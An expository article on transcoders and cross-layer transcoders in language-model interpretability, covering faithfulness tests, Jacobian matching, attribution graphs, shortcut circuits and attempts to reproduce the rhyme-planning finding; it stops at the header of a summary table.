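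A transcoder can match the original layer well on average over general text and still have faults on a particular task. When GPT-2 continued "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", a few features from a transcoder for one of its late MLPs recovered most of the original preference for later years, while it took many more neurons to do as well. But performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature was added, which raised the probability of all years about equally. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer on this task.

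### A transcoder that memorizes an input

Olah's warning about models that replace a computation applies to transcoders, and Olah admits to having underestimated how radical a change they were from autoencoders. Replacing one layer at a time limits the problem, because each transcoder has to get from the layer's true input to its true output in a single nonlinear step. That leaves little room for a different mechanism, though Olah's toy example shows that one is still possible.

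The layer in this example returns the absolute value of each entry of its input, which takes two ReLU neurons per entry:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs with few nonzero entries, it learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responded specifically to p and produced p as its output:

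p · ReLU(λp·x − b)

Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The three ordinary features for the first three entries also shifted so that they no longer activated on p.

Training favours this because the feature gets the right answer at p with one active unit, while the true mechanism needs three, so the sparsity penalty is smaller. At p, the dot product p·x is 3, so with λ = 1 and b = 2 the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1 and its output is exactly p. The table shows what happens near p if this feature acts alone, listing only the first three entries.

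| Input | Correct output | Activation of the datapoint feature | Its output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.02 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |

Lowering the first entry to 0.9 should change only the first output, but the datapoint feature lowers all three. The last row exaggerates the problem, since a trained transcoder would probably use other features for an input that far from p. Still, anyone reading the transcoder would conclude that the layer recognizes p as a whole, even though the layer treats p like any other input.

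Olah found that the amount of memorization depended on how often the input repeats multiplied by how strongly training penalizes active features. Web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so transcoders for language models could easily meet both conditions for memorization. Deleting every datapoint feature would be a poor remedy, because language models do memorize some text, and a faithful transcoder needs a feature for each passage the original model has memorized.

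### Matching the Jacobian

At p itself the datapoint feature makes no error, so comparing outputs there can't expose it. Comparing Jacobians can. Near p, each output of the true layer depends only on its own input, so on the first three entries the Jacobian is the identity matrix:

1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1

Each output of the datapoint feature depends equally on all three inputs:

1 1 1
1 1 1
1 1 1

The matrices differ by 1 in six places, so the squared difference between them is 6. Olah therefore proposes adding this difference to the transcoder's loss:

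‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²_F

The subscript F means that the squares of all the entries are added up. Comparing weights directly would be less informative, because very different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering a layer's neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change what the layer computes. Neither change affects the Jacobian, which for a ReLU layer is the sum of the products of each active neuron's output and input weights. Comparing Jacobians across many inputs also shows which neurons are active together.

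Computing the full matrices would be very expensive. In a model whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries, and there is one for every token. Olah's cheaper method multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results:

‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

The average of this over many random vectors is proportional to the full squared difference, and we can compute each product without constructing the matrix. In the toy example, suppose every entry of v is 1 or −1. Of the eight possible vectors, the two whose entries all have the same sign give 12, and the other six give 4. The average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6, the same as before.

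Adding this term to the loss removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for the three entries were still slightly inaccurate. Olah presents the method as a preliminary idea and tested it only on this toy layer.

Training could also correct a transcoder's Jacobian while leaving the wrong mechanism in place, by using features that are barely active. For example, a feature with activation ReLU(10x − 9.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at x = 1, so it hardly affects the output or the sparsity penalty, but its slope is 10. Researchers studying adversarial attacks on image classifiers found a similar problem, which they call gradient masking. Olah reports that a penalty closer to counting active features helps considerably, because it penalizes a barely active feature more relative to a strongly active one. Another option is to penalize the size of each feature's contribution to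 the Jacobian.

Even a faithful transcoder should not match the original layer's Jacobian perfectly if the layer is in superposition. Suppose a layer spreads one concept over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. When only that concept is present, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the concept itself and nine small ones for the other concepts. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions.) A transcoder that matched all ten would model the interference along with the concept.

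### Features that copy single neurons

Researchers can also use Jacobians to test transcoders already in use. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many features closely copy individual neurons in the original layer. This is surprising, since researchers adopted transcoders largely because neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret.

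The MLPs in these models differ slightly from the basic design. Each neuron takes two readings of the input, gᵢ and uᵢ, and its activation is

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ)uᵢ

where σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units, each with its own input direction. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same direction as those of one such unit. The table uses a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as the cutoff and averages over the first and second halves of each model's layers.

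| Model | Share of all features, early layers | Share of all features, late layers | Share of active features, early layers | Share of active features, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, sparser transcoder | 2.6% | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |

Neuron features are usually a small minority of all features, but they activate much more often than the rest. In the late layers, they made up at least half of the active features in 7 of the 13 transcoders. The share depends on the cutoff and the layer. With a cutoff of 0.6, it was 83% at a layer two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B.

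A neuron feature corresponds to something in the original layer, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder, unlike Olah's datapoint feature. But it can still simplify the neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature activated only about a third as often as its neuron. If a feature just copies a neuron, a researcher could have studied the neuron directly.

The other features look less faithful. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer, following Lindsey, Chen and colleagues in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are the same up to scale. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the other features alone.

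Sparsity explains part of the low total. A transcoder with 47 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 47, while the original layer's can have a rank in the thousands. But keeping the same number of the layer's own neurons and switching off the rest gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher in the late layers. Superposition might also explain some of the mismatch, since copying neurons also copies their interference. But features that captured clean concepts spread over several neurons should still match the largest parts of the Jacobian, and 0.05 is probably too low for that. The test covers only the effect of very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check whether larger interventions affect both layers alike.

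They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features in one that had a close match in the other. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a match, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of these were neuron features. Making the transcoder 30 times wider therefore produced only about 12,000 more stable features. The original layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each sign counts separately.

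These transcoders used TopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token. Most of the 13 open-source transcoders instead use JumpReLU, which switches a feature off unless its activation passes a learned threshold. In a JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred across runs, though only 13,000 were neuron features. The paper's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the original layer is therefore too strong. But recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is faithful. Olah's datapoint feature would probably recur in every run, because the repeated input that causes it is in the training data.

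Another experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows that two transcoders can fit a layer equally well with largely different sets of features. When they started the encoder vectors at the directions of neurons, 92% of the vectors ended up fairly close to a neuron's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.5), compared with 11% when they started them at random. Both kinds of transcoder reached the same loss, but the ones started at neurons reached it faster.

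### Neurons as the replacement

If so much of a transcoder's faithfulness comes from neurons, researchers could try to build the replacement model out of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 32 to 128 most active neurons for each token. On its own this worked badly, and in Gemma 3 4B the error in the layer's output was larger than if they had always predicted the average output. They then trained a linear map to correct the output y of the remaining neurons:

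ŷ = W_recon y

With this correction, the replacement model's output probabilities were closer to the original model's, by KL divergence, than those of a model with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed each layer's output substantially better. Adding a second linear map, from the layer's input, narrowed the gap in reconstruction but did not improve the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

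That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The linear map's training loss included the KL divergence, while the standard transcoder loss contains only reconstruction and sparsity. Braun and colleagues showed with end-to-end autoencoders how much such a change of loss can improve the outputs. A lower KL divergence is also evidence only that the outputs agree. The better reason to expect similar internal steps is that the remaining neurons belong to the original model, although the trained map mixes their outputs in a new way.

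Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair, then looked at the text that activated each most. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each responded to several concepts, while some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner signal for the colour. The researchers are unsure whether the original model itself represents these combinations. A later layer would have to respond to the combination as a unit, and a readable transcoder feature doesn't show that it does.

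The neurons that a transcoder copies can be important to the model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B relies on a few dozen neurons in one layer for addition, and the transcoder features that matched them were the only ones with strong effects. Ablating their contributions reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Replacing many layers at once

Errors can build up when transcoders replace many layers, as they did with Chen and colleagues' autoencoders. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how AI agents store and use facts from earlier conversations, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs in Qwen 3 models with transcoders. They report very close agreement between the original and replacement models' most probable next tokens.

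| Model | Same most probable token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

The test used 50 prompts for each of three memory operations, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 of 150 prompts. It covered one token per prompt, right after a fixed opening such as `{"event":"`, where the model chooses between four commands. Agreement is easier there than in open-ended text. Mao and colleagues don't say whether they kept the error terms that correct each transcoder on a particular prompt. If they did, close agreement would be almost automatic.

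In the smallest model, ablating ten features reduced the probability of the chosen command by 0.259 more than ablating ten random ones did. For extracting facts and answering questions, the differences were only 0.004 and 0.012. Mao and colleagues argue that the 98.7% agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuit for these two operations. It doesn't, because a transcoder can preserve the output and still divide the computation into features differently from the original. The computation may also involve more than ten features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the difference for extracting facts grew from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with a hundred.

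Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, ran a harder test on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates an image by removing noise in four steps. Its first 19 blocks have separate MLPs for the image and the text prompt. They replaced both MLPs in the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, and used no error terms. They did not change the attention layers, the remaining 3 of the 19 blocks, or the 38 blocks that follow. Because each image passes through the model four times, errors could accumulate across steps as well as layers.

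Across 512 prompts, the replacement model's final internal representation of the image had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original model's. This figure is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the similarity between images generated from the same noise but different prompts. In the examples shown, the replacement model kept the composition, object placement and style, but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. An explanation based on these transcoders is therefore more credible for why a picture contains a cat than for how the model draws the cat's fur.

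Mazur and colleagues also intervened on individual features, using transcoders only in the layers that contained those features and leaving the other layers as they were. Attribution graphs had suggested that the text prompt matters mainly in the early steps. Reversing and amplifying the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 images, according to people who did not know which intervention had produced each image. The same change in the last two steps did not remove the cat from any image.

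This experiment is better evidence about FLUX than the similarity of the final images, because nearly all of the original model was still running. But the researchers multiplied the features' activations by −30, which pushes them far outside their normal range. The experiment shows that a change along these directions can remove a cat if it is made early enough, but it is weaker evidence of how much the features contribute when the model draws a cat normally.

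## Cross-layer transcoders and circuit tracing

Mazur and colleagues gave each MLP its own transcoder, so a concept that persists through ten layers may need ten separate features. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The team replaced all the model's MLPs with these features, then traced how the features lead to a particular output.

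### Features that write to many layers

Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ the output of the original MLP there. The transcoder computes the activations a_ℓ of the features at that layer, then predicts the MLP's output from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

The original model stays frozen, and training minimizes

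L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first term is the prediction error at every layer. In the second, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, wᵢ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. Tanh levels off at 1, so for strongly active features the penalty is close to a count of them.

Most of a cross-layer transcoder's parameters are in its decoders. Ameisen and colleagues' research model has 18 layers, 17 of them with an MLP. Separate transcoders for these layers would need 17 decoder matrices, whereas a cross-layer transcoder needs 153. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for this model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they trained one with 30 million features, about 235 active per token, and an error of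 21.7%. They estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours to train on one H100 chip.

### Running the model without its MLPs

The replacement model is the original with every MLP output swapped for the transcoder's prediction. Its attention layers work as usual. Errors from earlier layers make the inputs to later layers slightly wrong, so the transcoder runs on activations unlike those it was trained on.

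With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. The test used short passages from the Pile, excluding its books, and kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Dropping the confident predictions makes the test harder, since those are the easiest to reproduce, but dropping the wrong ones probably makes it easier. The 50% figure therefore doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary text, and it isn't comparable with the 98.7% that Mao and colleagues measured on a choice between four commands. Barez and colleagues still gave 50% for full replacement in November 2026.

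Full replacement is also difficult in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports a 2026 test in which a vision transformer stayed close to its original accuracy when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but became less accurate when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders behaved very similarly in this test.

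### An exact match by construction

An explanation of a model that agrees with the original half the time would not be very useful, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study, which they call the local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They fix the attention weights and the normalization divisors at the recorded values.
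3. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction.

The third step gives

ŷ_ℓ + (y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ) = y_ℓ

The prediction cancels out when the error term is added, so its quality doesn't affect the total. The same happened to the concept vectors in Steerling-8B when the remainder was included. Suppose one entry of an MLP's output is 10. A good transcoder might predict 9, which makes the error term 1, and an untrained one might predict −40, which makes it 50. The total is 10 in both cases. Each layer therefore passes the correct activations to the next, and the final logits exactly match the original model's.

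An exact match on the prompt is not evidence that the features describe the original's mechanism, because an untrained transcoder would also match exactly. The size of the error terms is more informative because it shows how much of the computation the features leave out. But even small errors don't establish that the features describe the mechanism, since a transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately by a different mechanism, as Olah's datapoint feature did.

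### From features to a graph

With attention and normalization fixed, features affect one another linearly up to each feature's own threshold. The local replacement model can therefore be drawn as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has a weight of the same form as Dunefsky and colleagues' connections between transcoders:

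A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where w_{s→t} adds up every direct path from s to t, including paths through attention heads. For example, if s writes to two layers below t, and t reads those contributions with strengths 0.3 and 0.2, then w is 0.5. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes, which typically leaves about a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group features with similar roles by hand. With Claude-style tokenization, the model can complete the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with a single token for "DAG". The simplified graph for this prompt has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote its first letter.

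The replacement score measures how complete a graph is. It is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced through features back to the prompt. The rest starts at error terms, which have no inputs and no explanation. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each node whose inputs are mostly features, was 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with the per-layer ones. These figures may not be typical, although cross-layer transcoders also did better on average.

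The method fails on some prompts. When a user disguised a request for malware with misspellings and odd capital letters, almost every node on those tokens was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. The transcoder was probably trained on little text like this.

### What fixed attention leaves out

Fixing the attention weights also means that a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. In the Aunt Sally example, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to "Sally" in the answer. It leaves out the interesting part, which is that the head attended to "Sally" because the word followed "Aunt".

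The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" because of features on the token "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. A separate search found three features that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features affect the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases the missing attention circuits make their graphs "essentially useless".

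Draye and colleagues' sparse attention has since made it easier to find which heads carry an edge, though in a retrained model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to attention but did not find units of computation spread over several heads.

### Testing the graphs in the original model

Since agreement on the prompt is guaranteed, Ameisen and colleagues rely on interventions. In one case study, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The graph showed one path computing the last digit and others estimating the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept its estimate of the tens. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the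 same reasoning predicts. The two paths seem to be separate, but the graph doesn't reliably predict the exact answers.

For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how other features' activations changed in the original model. The graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, based only on the size of each effect and not its sign.

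Part of that agreement is also automatic. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Researchers ablate A by subtracting its decoder vectors from the model's activations, then measure B with the transcoder's encoder. The edge from A to B was computed from these same decoder and encoder vectors, so with attention fixed, B has to fall almost as predicted. Only the effects on C and the word test whether the original model's MLPs behave as the graph implies. The 0.72 correlation includes both direct and indirect effects, so the correlation for indirect effects alone could well be lower.

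A third test compares how the models' internal states shift in response to the same small change. Ameisen and colleagues made such a change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the mismatch grew considerably over the following layers. The shifts differed even more in size than in direction, which the team suspects is because the normalization divisors are fixed only in the replacement model.

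Cross-layer transcoders had a much higher replacement score than per-layer ones, but they were not clearly better at predicting what happens when something inside the model changes. Their cosine similarities on this test were roughly the same. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error after one layer, although errors in the largest per-layer transcoders then accumulated slightly faster.

Bigger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these changes and much worse at predicting their size. This may be because their features become too specific. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no feature that was active on all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw a related pattern when they enlarged the transcoders of a four-layer language model from about 4,000 to 32,000 features. Nearly all the extra features came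 into use, but they mostly split old features into narrower versions.

### Copenhagen without the intermediate steps

Cross-layer features shorten the paths through a graph. On one analogy prompt, paths from the tokens to the output had an average length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difference with "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer graph replaces all seven with features in layer 1.

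Researchers often want a single cross-layer feature to replace features that repeat the same information at successive layers. The norm of the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information to stop it from fading. Representing this repetition with seven separate nodes, for example, only clutters the graph. A single feature also removes the risk that one missing connection between those nodes will break the path.

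But the per-layer graph also shows some Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the mechanism.

### A transcoder that skips a step

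Nobody knows the true circuit for the Copenhagen prompt, so it can't show which graph is right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a tiny network whose circuit the researchers wrote by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

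e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second MLP has one neuron, which reads those results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It outputs 1 only if both XORs are true, so the network needs two steps. Each of the nine quantities has its own place in the residual stream.

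Both kinds of transcoder, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed the two MLPs' outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder learned the two steps. The cross-layer transcoder used eight features, all in the first layer. Four each activate on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and write the results for both MLPs at once. The other four activate on inputs that make one of the XORs false.

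A simplified version of one such feature is

s = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

The feature has an activation of 1 on the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 and 0 on every other input. When active, it can write e = 1 and g = 1 to the first MLP's output and i = 1 to the second's. A reader of the resulting graph would conclude that the network looks up the answer directly from its inputs.

The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the length of a feature's joined decoder vectors. Suppose s writes only the first MLP's results, (1, 1), and a second feature with a decoder of length 1 writes i. Before the tanh, the penalty for the two features is √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41. If s writes all three results, (1, 1, 1), the penalty is √3 ≈ 1.73. Writing the second MLP's output through s therefore adds about 0.32 to the penalty, while using a separate feature adds 1. With c = 1, the tanh widens the gap,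 making these increases about 0.05 and 0.76. The shortcut adds no reconstruction error to offset the lower penalty, so the training loss doesn't discourage it.

Comparing outputs can't reveal the skipped step, but erasing the first MLP's results before the second MLP reads them can. On the same input:

| | Result that the second MLP should write |
|---|---|
| Original network | 1 |
| Original network, with e and g erased | 0 |
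| Cross-layer transcoder | 1 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, with e and g erased | 1 |

The erasure makes the original lose the answer, because its second neuron depends on e and g, but the transcoder keeps it, because s had already read a, b, c and d. A Jacobian comparison of the kind Olah proposed would also show that the original and the transcoder depend on different inputs.

This proves that the training objective allows an unfaithful circuit and can favour one. It doesn't show how often that happens in a language model. With only 16 inputs, a lookup table needs very few features, but replacing a long computation over ordinary text with a single step might take so many that the objective would no longer favour the shortcut.

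### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If language-model transcoders also take such shortcuts, a disproportionate share of the computation should happen in their early layers. The same researchers tested this by training cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly on the same data, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

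They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on memorized passages, hand-written prompts and text from the internet. Contributions built up fairly evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. They used existing transcoders from different teams, so other differences in training may account for some of the gap. Features that persist across layers for good reason, as a Copenhagen feature might, also count towards the earliest layer in which they appear.

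The most detailed comparison uses the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contains two groups of features near the end, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. This suggests that the model applies general grammar and adds a little memorized information. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb features. It connects the answer mostly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. This pattern suggests pure memorization.

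Outside the licence, the verb features activated as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorized. Since these directions affect the original model in both settings, the cross-layer graph probably omits a real part of its computation. The experiment is weaker evidence that the rest of the per-layer graph is right, and the researchers accept that this graph might include intermediate steps that the model doesn't perform.

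### Does a skipped step matter?

In an online discussion of this work, one reader questioned whether the toy example was a real failure, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about the model's behavior on new inputs. The transcoder had been right on every input the toy network was designed for, so the reader suggested trying other numbers.

The simplified feature above differs from the original on some other inputs. If a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the original computes e = 3 and i = 2, while the shortcut computes s = 3 + 1 + 0 − 3 = 1 and writes i = 1. The full transcoder has other features that could change its answer, but nothing in its training would make it match the original on such inputs.

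One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two programs can both multiply numbers correctly using different methods, much like Olah's two sorting algorithms. Another reader pointed out that a single MLP could compute the toy function, and doubted that the transcoder's shortcut was a problem. The researcher answered that the transcoder is meant to explain how this network solves the task, and this network uses two steps.

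The disagreement narrows if we also expect an explanation to predict the effects of interventions. A company that wanted to stop the toy network from giving an answer could erase e, f, g and h. According to the shortcut circuit, this would do nothing, so a company that relied on it would make a practical mistake even if the network never saw an unusual input. The reader's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to forecast the outputs of an unmodified model, though it still requires tests on inputs that the transcoder has not seen.

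### Changes to the training

The most direct of several remedies proposed alongside the XOR example is to penalize the length of each decoder vector separately. In the example, the penalty for s would then be √2 + 1 whether it wrote both MLPs' outputs or left one to another feature, so the shortcut would no longer lower the penalty before the tanh is applied. A reader who had tried this on transcoders for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed over the layers, and found the penalty harder to tune.

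Another option is to limit how many layers a feature can write to. If each feature could write only to its own layer and the next four, a model with 80 layers would need 390 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. Training would take less compute, and a feature could not jump from the first layer to the last. It could still skip a step within its five layers, as the toy transcoder did with only two layers. The researchers also proposed rewarding features that track the original model's neurons, but had not tested this systematically.

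*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) changes how active features are selected. It keeps a fixed number per token across the whole model, and how they are divided between layers is learned during training. On Qwen3-8B-Base, this gave lower reconstruction error and higher replacement and completeness scores than keeping a fixed number per layer. Most active features were in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, whereas in GPT-2 most were in the first layer.

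A heavy first layer is therefore not inevitable. But a rule that only counts active features doesn't penalize extra decoder vectors, which should strengthen the incentive to skip steps. A feature in layer 15 can skip the work of layer 16, just as one in layer 1 can skip the work of layer 2. The scores can't rule out skipped steps because they only measure how much of a graph runs through features. Erasing intermediate results, as in the XOR network, would be a better test.

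### Trying to reproduce the rhyme experiment

Most of these tests cover small parts of a graph, but one of the method's best-known findings is larger. According to the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

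Anthropic's team then suppressed those features and injected one for "green", which changed the last word only when done at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a word at that point made the line end with it 70% of the time. The team found planned-word features in about half of the poems it examined, so the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may miss some plans.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested whether the result extends to open models, using seven combinations of four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six public cross-layer transcoders. Jacopin first cut each poem off just before the rhyming word and tried the intervention at every position. As in Claude, it worked at only one position in every combination, but that position was the last token of the prompt or the one before it, never a line break. The injected word became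 likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random features also had their strongest effect at the last token, though that effect was much weaker, so the position alone is weak evidence of planning.

A model that only has to supply the last word of a line has nothing left to plan, so Jacopin cut the poems off at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one version of the test on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme was unaffected. One typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out.", where "around" was the injected word and "out" was the rhyme the poem called for.

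These interventions might have failed because they used the wrong features. Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words, which could have missed a more abstract plan, whereas Anthropic's team found its features by tracing back from a finished line. The last experiment avoids this problem by using no transcoder. Jacopin took two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme, and copied Gemma's entire internal state at the line break from one to the other. Gemma's next line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have detected an effect as small as 1.4%.

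This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't keep a plan for the rhyme at the line break. It is weak evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is far larger, and Jacopin presents the result as a limit on where the finding applies rather than a refutation. With the same procedure, the largest relative effect varied by more than six orders of magnitude between combinations of model and transcoder, and it depended more on the transcoder than on the model.

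Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found some planning in larger open models. They used per-layer transcoders to trace circuits in Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When asked to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model chose "an" because features for "accountant" were already active. Suppressing those features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped smaller models that had wrongly chosen "a".

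The results for rhymes were more mixed. Near the end of the second line, the larger models retrieved the sound they needed from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is substantial, since even the largest model rhymed only about 60% of the time without intervention. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't make the new one any easier to reach. The models retained a sound without composing the line around it, which is less planning than Anthropic reported for Claude.

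*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, so size is not the only factor. In Gemma, a sparse autoencoder feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a plan would be useful, but not after the second. The corresponding feature in Llama did not respond to line breaks in this way. These results, obtained without a cross-layer transcoder, support the idea that some models prepare a rhyme at the line break. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the original graph from end to end, because both Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary.

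## What each test of sameness can show

Researchers have used seven main tests to compare an altered model with its original. Few altered models have results on more than two or three of them.

| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
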